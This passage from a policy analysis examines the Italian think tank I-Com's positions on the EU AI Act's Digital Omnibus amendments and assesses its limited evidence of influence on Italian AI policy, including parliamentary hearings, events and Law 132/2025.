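| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties start 2 August 2026 | Start depends on standards being ready, with a final deadline | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties start 2 August 2027 | Start depends on standards being ready, with a final deadline | 2 August 2028 |
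| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | No binding duty on companies | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Systems that a provider exempts from the high-risk class | Provider registers them | No registration | Provider registers them |
| National sandboxes | Ready by 2 August 2026 | Wider use, plus an EU-level sandbox | Ready by 2 August 2027 |
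| AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned |

The new ban applies to providers whose systems are intended to produce such images, or can easily produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Users break it only if they use a system for that purpose. Some duties moved to a later year, but most of the transparency rules kept their original date of 2 August 2026. Providers of content generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking what their systems produce.

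Several smaller changes address complaints from industry. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrows the meaning of "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. Software used only for convenience, performance or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger people. Small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, can use a simplified form for technical documents. The Commission can also waive particular AI Act duties for products whose safety laws protect people at least as well.

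### The arguments for and against

The best argument for the delay is that the technical standards companies need to apply the high-risk rules were late. The rules are written in general terms, and companies rely on the standards to know what, say, adequate accuracy means for a given product. Many of the national bodies that check compliance were also late. The European Parliament and Council concluded in the law's recitals that this had made the burden heavier than expected. Small firms suffer most, because a legal analysis costs about the same whether a company has 20 customers or 20,000.

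Industry groups went further. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, proposed removing machinery, medical devices and radio equipment from the Act's direct scope and adding AI requirements to their existing safety laws where necessary. VDMA, which represents machinery makers, called for deleting the provision that classifies AI in such products as high-risk. According to Caramitti and da Empoli, DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to abolish the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk AI must carry out. Lawmakers kept the assessments but let organisations reuse work they have already done under the GDPR.

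The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) called the package deregulation under another name and objected that the Commission was reopening the GDPR and the AI Act without a proper impact assessment. It argued that weakening data protection while delaying AI duties would leave a gap just as the risks were growing, and it expected large non-European technology companies to benefit most. The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of cutting paperwork but had serious concerns about delaying the AI duties. They also opposed ending registration, because the savings would be negligible and the public would no longer be able to see which systems providers had themselves judged exempt.

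Some legal scholars think the Act was already too weak. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, criticises it for leaving crucial tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or redress. If they are right, registration matters more than its modest cost suggests, because outsiders can use it to spot a provider that has wrongly exempted itself.

The critics won on registration and kept part of the literacy duty, but lost on the delay. A 16-month postponement is hard to reconcile with the commitment in the recitals not to lower the level of protection. Until December 2027, a job applicant rejected by a badly tested program will have to rely on older privacy and discrimination laws. Whether the delay was justified depends on how many companies could have complied in August 2026 without standards, which nobody seems to have measured.

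The delay also probably won't do much for AI adoption, I-Com's main concern. Both I-Com papers reproduce Eurostat figures on EU firms that considered AI but don't use it. Of these firms, 53% cited unclear legal consequences, so the law does matter, but 71% cited a lack of expertise. Most ordinary business uses of AI aren't high-risk, and a later deadline doesn't make the rules clearer.

### Where I-Com stood

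I-Com's February 2026 paper did not take sides. Caramitti and da Empoli set out the views of BEUC, DIGITALEUROPE, VDMA and the data protection authorities fairly, and ended with open questions, including whether delaying the high-risk duties might itself create uncertainty. I-Com presented the paper at a policy breakfast on 4 February. According to I-Com's *Policy Breakfast* (2026), participants generally agreed on streamlining the rules while preserving a high level of rights protection, a position that both BEUC and VDMA could accept.

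Ala and six colleagues, including da Empoli and Compagnucci, took more definite positions in the June 2026 report, which closed a second round of events called Cantiere Europa+. They proposed a "burden-reduction test" for every amendment. Each change would have to remove duplication, clarify a duty or make the law work better, without adding exceptions and procedures.

They then applied the test to the general Omnibus and found two failures. They objected to the Commission's proposal that information should count as personal data only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person concerned. They argued that regulators and business partners often can't know what an organisation is able to identify, so whether data was personal could depend on facts only the holder knows, and enforcement would slow down while authorities investigated. They also saw no need for a new power to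 refuse "abusive" requests by people for their own data, since the GDPR already lets companies reject excessive requests and disputes over motives would only add litigation.

This is I-Com's strongest work on digital regulation, and it goes against what some companies wanted. VDMA, for example, openly supported the new definition of personal data. I-Com also defended some of the GDPR's costs, comparing them to the fishing revenue a country gives up to protect the sea. That defence is in tension with the 2024 letter. But I-Com didn't take a side on the proposal closest to Meta's request, which would let developers rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data. It reported only the objection that national consent rules could still leave companies with up to 27 different regimes.

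The report's main recommendation on the AI Act was to make sandboxes a normal part of enforcement, with enough money, easy access for small firms and the direct involvement of data protection authorities. This develops a point from the 2023 brief and is sensible, because a sandbox can show a small company what a vague duty means for its product. The Omnibus makes this harder. Countries now have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, four months before the first high-risk duties start, which leaves very little time to test a system and pass on the lessons. The report mentions the new deadline but does not comment on it.

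The paper also does not answer the question I-Com raised in February about the delay. Lawmakers had partly answered it by replacing the floating start date with fixed ones.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, the advice is closer to the interests of I-Com's known backers. The authors wanted the Digital Networks Act to keep private networks, including those linking data centres and cloud services, outside the telecoms authorisation regime. They also warned against pushing European businesses towards home-grown technology that is worse or more expensive. Both positions would suit Amazon and Google, although the second also follows from da Empoli's long-held view that adoption matters as much as invention. I-Com's *From Dialogue to Delivery* says that sponsors spoke at the closing conference, but its account doesn't name them.

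Little of the criticism reached the public. I-Com's press release, *Per un’Europa più competitiva servono regole più semplici* (2026), leads with the need for simpler rules and discusses the Omnibus in a single passage, with nothing about personal data or fundamental rights. Eunews' *I-Com* (2026) covered the report as a story about energy, cars and medicines. A reader of the release would think I-Com supported simplification without reservation, although it had found that parts of the package would make the law more complicated.

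### General-purpose models and severe risks

Both 2026 papers describe the Act's rules for general-purpose models. All developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some relief for open models. Developers of models with "systemic" risk must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations can give it this status. Ala and colleagues mention codes of practice as a way for companies to show compliance, but don't assess the code for general-purpose models that the Commission published in July 2025. In its papers on the Act, I-Com takes no position on severe risks from advanced models, such as help with building weapons or loss of human control.

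## How much has I-Com influenced AI policy in Rome and Brussels?

I-Com has good access to AI policymakers, particularly in Rome, but there is little sign of its research in official documents and no public evidence that it changed a law. The best case for its influence on policy is one of the oldest, from 2019, when da Empoli helped write proposals for a ministry. The government later used those proposals in a national programme.

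I-Com's access to policymakers, their use of its work and its effect on policy are easy to confuse. A politician who speaks at an I-Com launch has given the institute access. A committee that cites an I-Com study in its report has used the institute's work. I-Com has had an effect only if the policy would have been different without it, which is hard to show for any think tank.

### Hearings in parliament

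Parliamentary committees in Rome have heard da Empoli on AI at least three times. The best documented hearing was on 23 July 2020, when two Senate committees, one for public works and communications and one for industry, heard him for an hour by video link. He was the only witness that morning.

He repeated his usual argument that policy should help firms adopt AI as well as develop it. According to the Italian Senate's transcript, he welcomed plans for a European cloud but warned that small firms should not end up with more expensive or worse services than non-European suppliers already offered. He supported the European Commission's plan to regulate high-risk uses more strictly, but thought one exception, which would let regulators add uses to the high-risk group in exceptional circumstances, was too vague. He also didn't want products containing AI to face much heavier rules than similar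 products without it.

For Italy, he proposed a network of Digital Innovation Hubs with local branches, which would train managers and advise small firms. He also wanted every degree course to include some teaching about AI, and said that rigid university curricula were a bigger obstacle than cost.

The senators asked mostly practical questions. Tiraboschi, of the centre-right party Forza Italia, asked how much it would cost to close Italy's skills gap and then keep workers' skills up to date, a figure she said politicians needed. Da Empoli answered that I-Com had made no such estimate but that he would take up the suggestion. Tiraboschi also asked why the hubs needed local branches and what AI could do for hotels. Croatti, of the Five Star Movement, asked whether foreign technology would "colonise" Italy and whether government incentives explained Italian firms' progress with robots. Da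 Empoli largely credited the Industria 4.0 incentives and hoped that measures for AI would follow the same path. The chair, Coltorti, asked how well EU countries were working together.

No senator promised to act on anything he said. But Tiraboschi used her first question to ask for a number she needed and hoped I-Com had, which shows how a think tank can become useful to a parliament.

The later hearings had more witnesses. The Chamber of Deputies' productive activities committee heard da Empoli on 27 September 2023, the same day as Meta and Microsoft. He was one of 82 witnesses in an inquiry that ran until the following February. *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (Camera dei deputati, 2025) records that he appeared before the labour committee on 6 December. Both hearings took place before the government presented its AI bill in 2024, and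 neither record shows I-Com testifying on the bill.

### The launch at the Chamber in June 2025

I-Com's access was most visible on 17 June 2025, when it presented its TeamSystem study in a hall of the Chamber of Deputies. Alberto Gusmeroli, who chairs the productive activities committee, promoted the event. The bill that became Law 132/2025 was then before the Chamber.

The guests had direct influence over AI policy. Federico Mollicone chairs the Chamber's committee on culture, science and education, and Laura Cavandoli sits on its finance committee. Mario Nobile runs AgID, the government's digital agency, which the bill was about to make one of Italy's two AI authorities. I-Com's press review also quotes Renato Loiero, an adviser to the prime minister. The programme included Giulia Pastorella of Azione, an opposition party.

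TeamSystem shared this access. Its director of marketing and institutional relations spoke at the event and called for simple incentives, including support for subscription software. Cavandoli described the research as TeamSystem's. She told an interviewer that tax breaks for ready-made AI software would help small firms, and that it would be "perfect" to have a partner supplying both the software and the equipment. Her answer suited TeamSystem, which sells such software, although nothing suggests that she took the idea from the company.

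### Brussels

The best-documented Brussels event is the 24 January 2024 presentation of da Empoli's book on ChatGPT. I-Com lists three guests: Brando Benifei, a co-rapporteur for the AI Act in the European Parliament; Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry; and Alberto La Bella, from Italy's representation to the EU.

The guests were well placed, but the event came too late to affect the main choices in the Act. Negotiators had reached political agreement about six weeks earlier, leaving mostly legal tidying and the formal votes. Sioli later became head of the Commission's AI Office, so the contact may have been more useful for influencing how the EU applies the Act than for shaping its text. I-Com's account summarises the book and mentions no request to the guests.

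The institute's February 2023 policy brief was better timed, since Parliament had not yet settled its position, but no public evidence connects the brief to an amendment. No Commission paper is known to cite I-Com's AI research either, although a single footnote would be easy to miss.

### Use of I-Com's research

The Chamber's 2023–24 inquiry is a fair test of whether officials in Rome use I-Com's work, because it was about AI in Italian business and da Empoli had testified. The committee's conclusions, in Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), cite no I-Com study in either the chapter on opportunities or the one on risks. Those chapters do cite other outside research, including work by McKinsey, a Harvard Business School experiment with Boston Consulting Group, and a Politecnico di Milano study with Google. They also repeat an estimate by the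 consultancy Ambrosetti and Microsoft that generative AI could add about €312 billion a year to the Italian economy.

Corporate backing evidently did not deter the committee. The simplest explanation is that I-Com had not yet produced its own large estimate for Italian business. The TeamSystem study came out 14 months later.

Politicians repeated I-Com's estimates. Cavandoli treated the "over a thousand billion" euros in extra revenue as an opportunity the study had demonstrated, and Mollicone quoted the gain of more than €10 million per adopting firm. This is the clearest use of I-Com's AI research by Italian policymakers, but it relies on the least reliable numbers in the study. A long, careful report with a modest estimate would probably have been quoted less.

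Mollicone went further and linked the study to legislation. He said he had presented a bill to encourage AI in small firms because he thought this strategic, "as the I-Com report also" argued. According to the press coverage, the bill dealt with vouchers, software that includes AI, and training. But he had already presented it when he spoke, on the day I-Com launched the study. Unless he had seen the findings in advance, they can only have supported a view he already held. All of these remarks come from I-Com's own press collection, and I-Com has no reason to include politicians who ignored or doubted the study.

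### The national AI strategy

Da Empoli more plausibly influenced Italy's national AI strategy, through the economic development ministry's 2019 expert group. The group met six times and split into smaller teams on subjects such as skills, the data economy and public administration. Its work went far beyond I-Com's usual themes, covering topics from disinformation to sustainable development. The ministry stressed that the proposals came from independent experts and did not bind the government.

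The ministry published the final text on 2 July 2020, three weeks before the Senate hearing. At the hearing, da Empoli spoke of "our" document and backed its proposal for a national AI institute, which he had also supported in his book. The government's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* later acknowledged that the document's proposals had contributed to the Strategic Programme on AI, which three ministries produced in 2021.

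This is evidence that officials used work he had contributed to. But he was one of 30 experts, the group published its proposals jointly, and the list of members doesn't give their employers, so there is little basis for crediting I-Com with any particular measure in the 2021 programme.

The government has since turned to other advisers. In November 2023, AgID (2023) announced a new committee of experts to help write the next strategy. Two months later, I-Com complained on its page about the book event that Italy still had no "real strategy" for AI. The strategy for 2024–26 appeared in July 2024.

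A 13-member committee is now helping to update it for 2026–28. The decree by Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026) names neither da Empoli nor anyone else from I-Com. The computer scientist Gianluigi Greco coordinates the committee, and most of the other members are academics or ministry nominees. Two of them, Paolo Benanti and Barbara Caputo, served with da Empoli as government experts in 2019.

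The new committee started work on 18 June 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo*, the aim is for Italy to be a producer of AI knowledge and technology and "not only a user". Da Empoli puts more weight on users, but the committee's official aims also include business competitiveness and skills, which are also priorities of his.

I-Com could still contribute from outside. The committee may hold hearings and request free studies from public or private bodies. Its members must keep the work confidential, so any influence I-Com has on the new strategy may never become public. The committee has until 31 January 2027 to finish.

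### What Law 132/2025 does

Law 132/2025 divides the main tasks of applying the AI Act in Italy between two government agencies, according to *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (Bonsignore, Checcacci and De Bosio, 2025). AgID promotes AI and oversees the bodies that check whether systems comply. The national cybersecurity agency, ACN, supervises AI systems and can carry out inspections. Financial regulators keep their existing roles in banking, markets and insurance.

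The European Commission, which has far more power than a think tank, had wanted Italy's AI authorities to be as independent as the country's data protection authority, but Italy kept its government agencies in that role.

Parliament left many details to the government, giving it twelve months to write decrees on matters such as AI training data, civil liability and the alignment of Italian law with the AI Act. The prime minister's office must also update the national strategy at least every two years. The law authorises up to €1 billion of public investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies.

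### One request, from I-Com to the law

I-Com's request for simpler incentives for small firms, including support for rented software, is worth tracking because it was central to the June 2025 launch. In I-Com's survey of small firms, 69.3% asked for tax incentives and 67.9% for government-funded training.

The Chamber's productive activities committee had called for targeted support in April 2024, before I-Com did, mentioning tax credits, vouchers and direct grants. Da Empoli had testified to that inquiry, but so had Confindustria, Google, Amazon Web Services and several associations of small firms. On 15 May 2025, a month before the launch, Gelmetti presented a Senate bill, *Disposizioni per la promozione e l'integrazione dell'intelligenza artificiale*, to promote AI in small and medium-sized firms.

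On the day of the launch, Confindustria made nearly the same request as I-Com. Giovanni Baroni, who led its small-business arm, asked for usable Transizione 5.0 tax credits and "simple and automatic" tools suited to small firms. His organisation had helped with I-Com's survey, so this was partly a joint campaign.

The final law gave them little of this. Article 5 of *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025) directs public authorities to promote the development and use of AI, and the Chamber added a reference to micro, small and medium-sized firms. The provision sets out a principle but includes no tax credit or voucher. The law also left the Transizione 5.0 rules unchanged.

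I-Com may not be responsible for even this small addition. Deputati PD, the opposition Democratic Party's group in the Chamber, credits one of its own amendments with adding the support for small and medium-sized firms. I-Com might have encouraged deputies to vote for the amendment, but nobody has produced a draft, letter or speech showing that it did.

The €1 billion is even weaker evidence of I-Com's influence. Mollicone described it at the launch as part of the existing bill, so it cannot have come from the study. I-Com also asked for support for those who adopt AI, whereas this money supports those who develop it, to use da Empoli's terms. Bonsignore and colleagues explain that the state will take stakes in innovative smaller companies with high growth potential and in possible "national technology champions". A start-up building AI tools could benefit, but a furniture maker that wants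 to rent such a tool could not.

Even a closer match between I-Com's requests and the law would prove little about its influence. Small firms dominate the Italian economy, so almost every party and business group wants to help them, and lawmakers could have reached the same result without reading I-Com. Better evidence would be an unusual proposal that I-Com made first and lawmakers then adopted in similar words, or an official who said the research changed their mind. I-Com's most unusual proposal is support for rented software, but TeamSystem, the company that worked on the study, was asking for it too. If a future incentive scheme covers subscriptions, it will be hard to separate I-Com's influence from TeamSystem's.
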